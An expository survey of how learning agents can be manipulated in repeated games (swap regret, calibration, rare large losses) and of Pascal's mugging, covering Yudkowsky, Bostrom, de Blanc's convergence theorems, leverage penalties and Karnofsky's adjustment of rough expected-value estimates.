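The theorem limits the principal's gain, which can differ from the agent's loss. Suppose the agent can pay 10 or refuse, and the principal can either punish a refusal, costing the agent 1,000,000, or let it pass. If the principal commits to punishing refusals with a probability slightly above 1 in 100,000, the agent does best to pay every time. The Stackelberg value of this game is 10, which is the most the principal could take anyway, so the limit doesn't help the agent. It loses 10 in every round even though its forecasts are accurate. In the long run, calibration keeps the agent from paying only when the real chance of punishment is too low to justify the payment.

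However, an agent may sometimes want to be manipulable. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider mention contracts in which both sides do better when the agent uses a manipulable algorithm.

The theorems describe the long run, which may take many rounds to reach. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs can still learn to earn V*. The principal tries strategies in long blocks of rounds, notes the agent's most common response to each, and chooses one that still works when the agent's forecasts are slightly off. But the bound on its shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/14), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many rounds.

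The agent's protection can also take a long time to take effect. In an example of Hartline's, when the principal plays Up and the agent plays Left, the principal gains 1, and the agent would have gained a small amount ε by playing Right instead. All the other payoffs are zero, and so is V*. An agent with an average swap regret of r may be giving the principal r/ε per round. If ε is 0.001, a swap regret of 0.001 is enough for the principal to gain 1 every round.

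An agent can also be well calibrated over a whole game but forecast badly for a stretch of it. Haghtalab and her coauthors describe an agent that always forecasts a 50% chance of each of two actions. If the principal mixes them equally for 10,000 rounds and then plays one of them 100 times in a row, the agent's calibration error over the whole game is only about 0.005, but its forecasts for the last 100 rounds are off by 0.5. An agent that is calibrated over every sufficiently long stretch would notice the change much sooner.

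Ordinary swap regret is also not enough in Bayesian games, where players have private information, or in extensive-form games, where they move in sequence. This is partly because the agent's overall behaviour no longer determines which plan it was following. If it faces two yes-or-no choices and says yes to each half the time, it may be choosing between "both" and "neither", or between "only the first" and "only the second". A rule for replacing plans can give different results in the two cases. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a new measure, profile swap regret, which uses the interpretation of the agent's behaviour that gives it the least regret. The paper proves that an opponent can manipulate a learner if and only if this measure doesn't vanish. It also gives an efficient algorithm that limits the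 opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game.

Several agents that would each be safe alone may not be safe together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each try to match the principal's choice of 0 or 1, while the principal gains 1 whenever the agents' choices differ. Both agents use the same no-swap-regret algorithm but randomise separately. If the principal alternates between 0 and 1, each agent stays close to 50–50, and they disagree about half the time. If the principal instead draws its choices at random from any fixed mix, one number tends to come up more often, so both agents lean towards it and disagree less. The principal therefore does better by alternating than with any fixed mix. The proven advantage is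 only about 0.00001 per round, but it doesn't shrink as the game goes on.

They also construct algorithms that protect the agents jointly. In every round, the agents must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. This can be extremely slow, and Collina and her coauthors prove that no fast method works for all games unless a standard assumption about the difficulty of such computations is false.

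### Rare, large losses in a long game

None of these works applies its theorem to disasters, so what follows is an inference from the form of the bounds. All the theorems assume that payoffs are bounded. If an agent has k actions, and its best and worst payoffs differ by h, Hartline shows that a standard algorithm has an average regret after n rounds of at most

2h × √(ln k / n)

A similar bound for swap regret is larger by a factor of √k.

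Suppose an agent loses h through one mistake and otherwise chooses perfectly. Its average regret is h/n, which is below the bound for every n. The guarantee therefore allows a single loss of the largest possible size, however long the game. Over 10,000 rounds with two actions, it allows about 167 of them. Average regret must still approach zero as the game gets longer, but the total regret that the bound allows keeps growing.

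An opponent can exploit this room. Suppose the principal can buy 1,000,000 of cover for 100 in each round and can stage a loss whenever it likes. The agent sells only if it thinks the chance of a loss is below 1 in 10,000, and it forecasts by dividing the number of losses so far by the number of rounds. The principal buys cover in the first round and stages a loss, so the agent stops selling. The principal then stages no losses for 10,000 rounds, which costs it nothing because it has no cover to pay for. Once the forecast falls below 1 in 10,000, the agent sells again, and the principal stages another loss. The agent is certain to lose 999,900 about once every 10,000 rounds, or about 100 per round, for as long as the game lasts.

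The Stackelberg value of this game is zero, because a principal that openly committed to staging losses often enough to profit would find no seller. The agent loses anyway because it isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Its forecasts roughly match the overall frequency of losses, but a loss occurs in every round when it sells cover. But Haghtalab and colleagues weight each error by the share of rounds it affects, and the agent sells in only one round in 10,000, so its calibration error is only about 0.0001. Even with a proper calibration algorithm, an error that shrinks like 1/√T takes about 100 million rounds to get that low. Until then, the guarantee doesn't rule out losses on this scale, and the principal has time to stage 10,000 losses.

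The regret bound gives a similar figure. With two actions and a range of 1,000,000, it takes about 277 million rounds to bring the guaranteed average regret down to 100. Cover ten times as large would require a hundred times as many rounds, whereas checking a forecast against a clean record of independent trials would require only ten times as many trials. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. It could also refuse to sell such large cover, but that would protect it just as well if its forecasts were bad.

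A small average loss also doesn't protect an agent with reserves of 500,000, since the first staged loss bankrupts it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that the link between low swap regret and protection from manipulation doesn't carry over directly to games where players have budgets, although a different kind of learning algorithm can still provide that protection.

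If losses have no upper limit, there is no h to put into the formula. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) points out that the usual arguments and the usual ways of setting a learning rate don't apply when losses can be rare but extremely large. Work on this problem is recent, and *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) says it was the first to study such losses for a learner that sees how every available action would have done. Such work still has to assume that extreme losses are rare enough in a precise statistical sense, and an opponent who sets the stakes can violate that assumption. If the stake doubles in every round, each new stake is larger than all the earlier ones put together, so one bad round can wipe out everything the agent has gained.

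## Pascal's mugging and the premises behind it

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Yudkowsky's (2007) post *Pascal's Mugging* on the blog Overcoming Bias. The post imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

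Yudkowsky was challenging a way of assigning probabilities called Solomonoff induction. This formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. But a short program can describe an enormous number. If the fourth arrow adds ten bits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims rises from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky grants that magic powers would take a long program to describe, but no ordinary improbability is small enough to offset a number of this size. A person would dismiss the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built on these principles would pay, or do something much worse. He had no solution, but would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than handed over the five dollars.

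Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and used much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much. Pascal still refuses, because someone who might repay 100 livres is much less likely to repay 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers is one in a quadrillion, and his credence that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night is one in 10 quadrillion.

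The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values happy days linearly. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore make the trade exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected surplus of

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days

and Pascal hands over his wallet. Every quantity here is finite. That sets the case apart from Pascal's Wager, the argument for betting on God because heaven is infinitely good, which critics can dismiss by blaming the infinities.

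### The argument in four premises

Suppose the mugger has named a reward of N happy days, or threatened to take N away. Let p(N) be the amount by which paying raises the probability of the better result, in the agent's view. If v(N) is the value of N days and c is the cost of paying, the agent pays when

p(N) × v(N) > c

The mugger needs only one N for which this is true, and four premises guarantee that there is one:

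1. p(N) is above zero.
2. p(N) falls slowly enough, as N rises, that N × p(N) grows without limit.
3. Value rises in proportion to N without limit, or up to a limit so high that the mugger can find a large enough N below it.
4. The agent maximises expected value.

Someone who is certain that the mugger has no magic denies the first premise. Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero, so this person would have to remain certain even after watching the mugger work miracles. Someone without that certainty can still deny the premise, because p(N) is the difference that paying makes to the probability of the reward. If refusing is just as likely to bring a vast reward from some other magician, p(N) is zero even though the mugger might be honest. Those who propose that credences should fall as the stakes rise deny the second premise, and those who hold that utility is bounded deny the third.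 Those who ignore tiny probabilities, or give extra weight to the likelier outcomes, deny the fourth. Agents who refuse all threats as a policy can accept all four premises and dispute c, since giving in may cost more than five dollars if it attracts more threats.

The second premise depends on how quickly credence falls as the promised reward rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three cases. If credence falls more slowly than the reward rises, the mugger can always succeed by raising the offer. If it falls exactly as fast, the expected value, N × p(N), stays the same, so an agent that refuses a small promise will refuse a large one too. If it falls faster, large promises have a lower expected value than small ones.

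### Why the mugger asks for the odds first

Bostrom's mugger fails while he names rewards and lets Pascal respond. He succeeds once he asks for Pascal's credence before naming the reward. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so nobody would want to go first. If the first player names n and the second names m, the game is the same when the rule is that the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. In the mugging, Pascal's odds are 1 in n and the mugger promises m.

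Pascal's answer to the question also commits him to the second premise. If the mugger would keep every promise he made, he would keep a promise of N days, whatever N is. Pascal's credence in the second claim, p(N), therefore can't be lower than his credence in the first, so it is at least 10⁻¹⁶ for every N. This means that N × p(N) grows without limit as N increases.

But this is Pascal's credence before he hears the promise, and the promise is itself evidence. If frauds name enormous figures more often than real magicians do, an enormous figure should make Pascal more suspicious, yet Bostrom's Pascal never revises his odds. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) defends him by arguing that the same magic would produce any amount, so the size of the promise is not evidence of whether the mugger has it. This answers the objection that larger rewards are harder to supply, which was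 Pascal's reason for doubting the 20,000 livres, but not the objection that frauds may be more likely to name enormous figures.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who has noticed that "the person who goes second can always win". He won't give a single number in advance, but he agrees to give a credence for each possible promise of x days:

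1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

On these odds no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising x days is 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that if he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise the same. The 2ˣ colleagues cancel the 1/2ˣ, so each possible x now adds

x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

to the expected value of paying. As x rises this approaches one millionth, and infinitely many terms of about a millionth add up to more than any finite number. Pascal thinks the story about the boss has only a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing every term by that figure still leaves an infinite total.

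Pascal could switch to credences that fall exponentially, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet, and he might need to change them again whenever the mugger added to the story. He could also refuse to give any credences, but then he would have to explain why he gives them for anything else. Hiller and Hasan instead look for equally large possibilities that favor refusing.

### The same trouble without a mugger

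Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that some agents face such infinite sums even if nobody tells them a story. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the world as an unknown function. The agent chooses a whole number as input, which represents an act, and receives a whole number as output, which represents the result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k.

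The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function, meaning one that some program can calculate, that fits the results so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. If we number all possible programs, the probability of the hypothesis given by program n is never below some positive amount that a computer could work out from n.
- Utility is unbounded, and a program can find outputs whose utility, good or bad, is larger than any chosen size.

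The expected utility of k is then a sum over all the hypotheses f, each with its probability p(f):

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms of this sum have a size of at least 1.

1. Let B(j) be the largest output that any program numbered up to j gives for the input k.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise there would be a computable function F that was always above B. But one can write a program that finds its own number, n, and outputs F(n). B(n) would then be at least F(n), which is a contradiction.
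3. Take the program that outputs B(j) and use it to build a new hypothesis. This hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, but for any untried input it predicts a result whose utility has a size of at least B(j).
4. The recipe for building these hypotheses is mechanical, so a computer can work out a minimum for their probabilities. Let 1/q(j) be a minimum that holds for the hypotheses built from all the programs up to j. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j.
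5. For each such j, the term has a size of at least B(j) × 1/q(j), which is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of this size can't converge to a finite total. Roughly, the agent's probabilities can shrink only as fast as some program could calculate, and the extreme outcomes repeatedly outgrow anything a program could calculate.

The result applies to every act the agent hasn't tried, including refusing to pay. A mugger only draws attention to one of the extreme hypotheses that the agent already holds. The theorem is also a more serious problem for the decision rule than the mugging is, because de Blanc's agent can't rank its options at all, whereas Bostrom's Pascal can still use the rule to reach a definite decision.

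*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If harms are unlimited, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined, even if benefits are limited. If benefits are also unlimited, it is always undefined.

According to the discussion site LessWrong, people sometimes misread the theorem as proving that any agent with unbounded utilities is inconsistent. The result also depends on the agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a loss of 2ⁿ a probability of 1/4ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The possible loss has no limit, but the expected loss is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* accordingly finds unbounded utilities acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. De Blanc's agent can't make them that unlikely, because it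 must take every computable hypothesis seriously.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or use a utility function that no program can calculate. It could also care about the world itself instead of its own perceptions, as someone cares about their family and not just about seeing them, although the theorem might extend to some of those utility functions too. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge.

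### A nearly certain loss that Pascal approves of

Pascal's mugging is neither a money pump nor a Dutch book, although *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes it as apparently one that the mugger can repeat until the agent is broke. Both require the agent to lose whatever happens, but Pascal gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to an outcome in which he gains 10¹⁸ days. The mugging also violates Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's condition that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, because the mugger knows whether he has magic and Pascal does not.

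Repeating the trade makes it look worse, but doesn't make the loss certain. Suppose the mugger returns every day for fifty years with the same offer, and Pascal's credence stays the same. Pascal gives up 18,250 happy days, and the chance that any of the promises comes true is at most about 2 in a trillion. By his own reckoning, his expected gain is about 1.8 million days.

Keeping a record of broken promises wouldn't help Pascal much. To refuse a promise of 10¹⁸ days, he needs a credence below 10⁻¹⁸ that the mugger will keep it. After n trials without a success, the upper bound on the probability is about 3/n, so he would need a record of three quintillion broken promises to support that credence. The mugger could then name a larger figure.

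Pascal would also approve of the trade in advance. In Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who maximise expected utility. Pascal considers each way a mugger might look and finds that accepting has the higher expected utility every time, so he plans to accept. Arnauld then asks him to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. His credence should really be the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers what looks like a 50% profit:

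- If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. This is really worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should refuse.
- If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. This is really worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should accept.

If Pascal's estimate of the chance that a mugger will keep his promise is surprisingly low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has raised the offer to match it. Pascal should therefore pay the muggers who seem less honest and refuse the ones who seem more honest. Allowing for error in the estimate changes how much the mugger has to promise, but some promise is always large enough.

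### Offers, threats and natural hazards

Suppose that an offer, a threat and a natural hazard each involve 10¹⁸ happy days and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and that giving up one day secures the reward or removes the danger. The agent's expected value, in days, is as follows.

| | Before the encounter | If it refuses | If it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0 | 0 | +99 |
| Threat | 0 | −100 | −1 |
| Natural hazard | −100 | −100 | −1 |

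In all three cases, paying is better than refusing by 99 days, so an expected-value maximiser pays. But the offer and the chance to remove an existing hazard improve the agent's prospects, while the threat worsens them even if the agent responds as well as it can. When Arnauld predicts another mugging tomorrow, Russell's Pascal calls it good news, which he could not say if the mugging were a threat. An agent that pays when threatened has a reason, by its own standards, to wish that fewer people made threats. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that other people would hear about the payment, which could encourage more threats, whereas paying to deflect an asteroid doesn't make further asteroids more likely.

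The table assumes equal probabilities, but the evidence for them is usually very different. A mugger chooses the figure after learning how the agent decides, and his word is the only evidence for it. An asteroid's size doesn't depend on anyone's decision rule, and astronomers can estimate how often one hits. *On expected utility, part 2* separates the discomfort of predictably losing on a long shot from two things a mugging adds, an adversary and a "made-up" probability. A natural hazard involves no adversary, but people can still make up its probability.

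Balfour describes a case between a mugging and a hazard. A stranger in a pub warns Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine, but the work will fail for lack of £2 unless Pascal buys the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so one in a quadrillion for both. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway, but a 99% chance of that only reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, which is still a lot for the price of a pint. The number of future lives comes from published estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable, rather than from the stranger. It is also finite, so a limit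 on utility lets Pascal keep his £2 only if it makes those lives count for much less.

The stranger then tells Pascal that the future of humanity will "mug" him for the rest of his life. For example, driving to one shop might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally absurd story about the other shop, so he might as well treat the risks as equal. The stranger answers that they are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so much at stake, even the smallest difference determines which shop he should choose.

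Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these far-fetched risks balance, as far as anyone can tell, but they don't say this of every small risk. Greenhouse gases from a single drive have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so Pascal should count the difference when he decides whether to take the car.

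## Replies that keep expected value: lower credences, opposite possibilities and refusing threats

Pascal can keep maximising expected value and still not give up his wallet if paying is worth less than the mugger claims. He might hold that his credence in the promise should fall as the promised reward grows, that refusing could bring as great a reward as paying, or that a reputation for giving in to threats would lose him more than the wallet.

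### A penalty for claims of great influence

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested the best-known way of lowering the credence. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others. Anyone told that they can do so should therefore doubt it, and should doubt it more the larger the number is. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, called this a leverage penalty and explained why it should be proportional to the number of people.

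A counting argument shows where the proportion comes from. Suppose a world contains M people, and at most d people have a decisive say in any one person's fate. Let L be the number of people who each decide the fate of N others, and count the pairs that consist of a decider and someone whose fate they decide. There are at least L × N such pairs, but no more than d × M, so

L × N ≤ d × M, and therefore L/M ≤ d/N

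A person picked at random from this world has at most a d/N chance of being such a decider. Yudkowsky sets d at 100, which allows for ten people sharing responsibility for an event and ten events that settle a person's fate. When N is a googolplex, it hardly matters whether d is 100 or 1, so we can take the prior probability to be 1/N.

The agent then looks at the evidence. Let R be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent really can affect N people than if it can't. By Bayes' rule, its credence becomes

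R / (N + R − 1)

which is close to R/N when N is much larger than R. The expected number of people helped is therefore about

N × R/N = R

The expected number of people saved doesn't depend on N. If the mugger's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, that number is about 1,000 whether he promises to save a million people or a googolplex, so he gains nothing by naming a larger figure.

### Evidence that the agent can't believe

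A steeper penalty would also stop the mugger, but it would make an agent reject such an offer even when given strong evidence for it. Yudkowsky illustrates this in "Pascal's Muggle", whose title uses the Harry Potter word for a person without magic. In his story, a man in the street offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent refuses because it thinks the chance of having so much influence is one in a googolplex or less. It still refuses after the man's clothes turn into robes full of tiny galaxies and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. Each bit of evidence can only double the odds, so the agent would need more than three googol bits to think the offer as likely as not, and its eyes deliver about a million bits a second.

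A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The agent rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, and people alive today could affect all of them.

With a penalty of exactly 1/N, the agent is just as sure that the man is lying, but it acts differently. Suppose the gap in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion. The agent's credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so the offer is worth a billion lives in expectation and the agent pays the five dollars. If the prior were 1/N², the same evidence would make the offer worth only a billion/N lives, which is almost zero when N is a googolplex. A penalty steeper than 1/N therefore makes the agent ignore almost any evidence.

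Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that an agent should pay the mugger while almost certain that the money will do no good, and he would sooner conclude that the agent's prior was wrong. An agent with well-calibrated priors should practically never see ten-billion-to-one evidence for a claim it had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so if it does, it has probably misjudged the claim. The mugger then asks him to imagine seeing such evidence and work backwards to the credence he must have now. Yudkowsky declines to revise anything until he sees the evidence. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but thinks it excusable in a mind with limited computing power.

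A coherent agent can't put off the question like this, because it should already give some credence to the leverage penalty being a mistake. Suppose that credence is one in a trillion, and that without the penalty the agent would give the mugger's promises a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ whatever their size. Its overall credence in a promise of N happy days is then at least 10⁻²⁸ for every N, so a promise of 10³⁰ happy days is worth at least 100 happy days. Yudkowsky replies to a similar argument from human fallibility that we can't give every strange claim some minimum credence, because the credences would add up to more than 1. That objection applies to claims that exclude each other, but a mugger who would keep a promise of N days might also keep one of 2N, so the credences in these promises can add up to more than 1.

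The counting argument also assumes that the number of people is finite. If there are infinitely many, we can number them and let person 1 decide the fate of the first N people, person 2 the fate of the next N, and so on. Everyone then decides the fate of N people, although only one person decides each fate. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on what cosmologists currently think about the size of the universe. Yudkowsky replies that if the problem arises only with infinity, infinity itself may be at fault.

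Another assumption is that the agent should reason as if it were picked at random from everyone who exists. If the mugger's story is true, only about one person in N meets him, so meeting him counts against the story by a factor of N. Solomonoff induction doesn't include this assumption. One commenter on the 2007 post pointed out that adding it would mean accepting the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in human history that there probably won't be vastly more people after us. Many people who want to refuse the mugger would be reluctant to accept that argument.

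Other commenters looked for threats that a count of people wouldn't cover. In one, the mugger threatens to fill a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, and in another he threatens a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky later proposed counting causes and effects instead of people, since only a tiny share of events can have a unique influence on N others.

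The penalty doesn't require an agent to dismiss every large stake. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and puts the prior chance of being among the early humans on whom all of it depends at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence. If we take our surroundings at face value, a look around the room provides more than enough, because hardly anyone in that long future would see what we see. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a 1/N prior would have us start out thinking that humanity has perhaps one chance in a trillion of doing anything about global warming. But overcoming that prior takes only 40 bits, and climate science has supplied many more.

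### One large promise or many small ones

Even with the penalty, the mugger's offer may look like a bargain. If R is 1, meaning that his words are no evidence either way, paying five dollars saves one life in expectation. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that thinks this too expensive and offers a penny to save one five-hundredth as many people. Its credence in the smaller promise is 500 times higher, so the penny also saves one life in expectation.

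*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a mugger who divides a request for 20 dollars into 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a proportionally smaller promise. It argues that only an agent with a proportional penalty would treat the single request and the divided one alike. This is wrong if the agent applies the penalty to each promise separately, because every promise is then worth one life in expectation, whatever its size. The 2,000 small promises are together worth 2,000 lives, while the large one is worth a single life. To treat the two alike, the agent has to apply the penalty to the total promised. The counting argument supports this, since it limits how many people an agent is likely to affect in total.

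Hiller and Hasan's Pascal ran into the same problem when the mugger's boss appeared. Until then, with a credence of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) in a promise of x days and a 1/2ˣ chance of hearing it, the expected value of paying was

Σ x / (2ˣ × 10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ days

because x/2ˣ adds up to 2 over all x, and x + 1,000 is close to 1,000 in all the terms that matter. (Hiller and Hasan give about 1 × 10⁻⁹, which is too low by half but makes no difference to the argument.) Once the boss's 2ˣ colleagues join in, the first thousand terms add up to only 0.0003 days, but the first million come to about 1 day and the first ten million to about 10. Pascal's credence of one in 10¹⁸ in the boss's story only means that it takes about 10²⁴ terms to reach one day.

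Pascal then changes his credence to 1/(10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)). Even with the colleagues, the sum is now only about 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ days. After he divides by 10 quadrillion for the implausibility of the story, it is 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴ days (Hiller and Hasan give 10⁻²⁵). But if the boss brings 4ˣ colleagues instead of 2ˣ, the terms approach x/10⁶, so the sum again has no limit.

What lets the boss win is that Pascal judges each colleague's promise separately. If 2ˣ colleagues each deliver x days, Pascal receives x × 2ˣ days in all, and a penalty on the total would allow for that. Yet a penalty on totals isn't sufficient either, because an agent can think of infinitely many stories, each with its own total, and each would add one life to the expected value. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with Solomonoff's penalty for complexity. If a hypothesis h has a complexity of K(h) bits and lets the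 agent affect N(h) people, the expected number before any evidence is

Σ 2^(−K(h)) × 1/N(h) × N(h) = Σ 2^(−K(h)) ≤ 1

The last step holds because the complexity weights are probabilities, so they can't add up to more than 1. With these credences, the sums that de Blanc showed to diverge have a finite total. Yudkowsky still called the problem wide open and worried that the combined prior might imply something crazy elsewhere.

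### Adjusting rough estimates

A more familiar reason to distrust huge figures is that they usually come from very rough estimates. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky illustrates the remedy with a website that rates beers. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the overall average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three real five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 real reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

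Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose experience suggests that the values of the actions open to an agent follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a certain action is worth X, and the error in such estimates is also normal, with a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, weighted by the inverse of each variance:

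adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. With an error of 10 it becomes 10/101, or about 0.1.

A mugger's claim is so rough that its error is about as large as the claim. Setting s equal to X gives

X / (X² + 1)

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A threat to harm a hundred people should then worry the agent less than a threat to harm one. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of assuming that a claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong. That sounds cautious, but it leaves a value of X/10,000, which the mugger can make as large as he likes. Karnofsky adds that donors who act on unadjusted estimates give charities a reason to announce ambitious programmes and keep quiet about the results. They are open to exploitation by anyone who makes a large enough claim and gives little evidence for it.

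An agent needs this adjustment even if nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose several options are equally good and the agent's estimates of them are right on average. The agent has probably overestimated the option with the highest estimate, so choosing it will tend to disappoint. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's 2006 finding that the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. An agent that looks through a long list of possible disasters and spends its money on the one with the largest expected loss is likely to have overestimated that expected loss.

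In the normal example, suppose three options have true values with a standard deviation of 1 and estimates with an error of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.2, but the option with that estimate will be worth only about 0.6 on average. Halving each estimate, as the formula requires, removes the bias. It doesn't change the choice here because all the errors are the same size, but it can when they differ. For example, an estimate of 3 with an error of 1 becomes 1.5, which is higher than the 0.1 that the estimate of 10 shrank to.

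The adjustment's success against a mugger depends on the normal prior. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that one should adjust estimates, but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution suits Pascal's mugging. Under a normal prior, the probability of a value more than 40 standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so the agent has all but ruled out enormous effects before hearing the mugger's claim.

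Suppose instead that one action in a million is worth 10⁹ and the rest are worth nothing. An unreliable adviser recommends half of the valuable actions and one in a thousand of the worthless ones. By Bayes' rule, a recommended action has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being valuable, so its expected value is about 500,000. The adjustment divides the adviser's figure by 2,000, but the result is still enormous.

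More ordinary disagreements about the prior also have large effects. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate that certain charities could save a life for 100 dollars and assumed it described the top 5% of them. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about 4,500 dollars to save a life. If they differ by a factor of only 10, it needs about 260 dollars.

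Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution to the optimiser's curse "straightforward", but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes this. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the prior. A beer-rating site can look up the average rating, but nobody has a record of how often people who claim to come from outside the universe tell the truth. Karnofsky himself thinks that people usually can't quantify the prior reasonably, and he prefers to rely on intuition and say openly that he is doing so.

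Philosophers often call an agent "dogmatic" for being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this confidence as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, because the alternatives do so badly. It grants that an agent whose credences fall as the stakes rise would still take some long shots. For example, under the leverage penalty, the agent that saw the sky open pays for a chance of a billion in a googolplex.

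### Rewards for refusing

So far Pascal has considered only what might happen if he pays the mugger. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger asks what might happen if he refuses. Perhaps one of the other figures in the alley will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer is outlandish too. The argument resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, that for every god who rewards belief there might be another who rewards disbelief.

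Let a be Pascal's credence that paying will bring him N days, and b his credence that refusing will. Paying is worth its cost c only if

(a − b) × N > c

If a and b are equal, the left side is zero however large N is. Hiller and Hasan think the mugger succeeds by drawing attention to the far-fetched rewards of one choice. Once Pascal notices that the other choice has equally likely and equally large rewards, he can cancel the two sets. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if Pascal gives it up, or into Pascal's sink if he keeps it.

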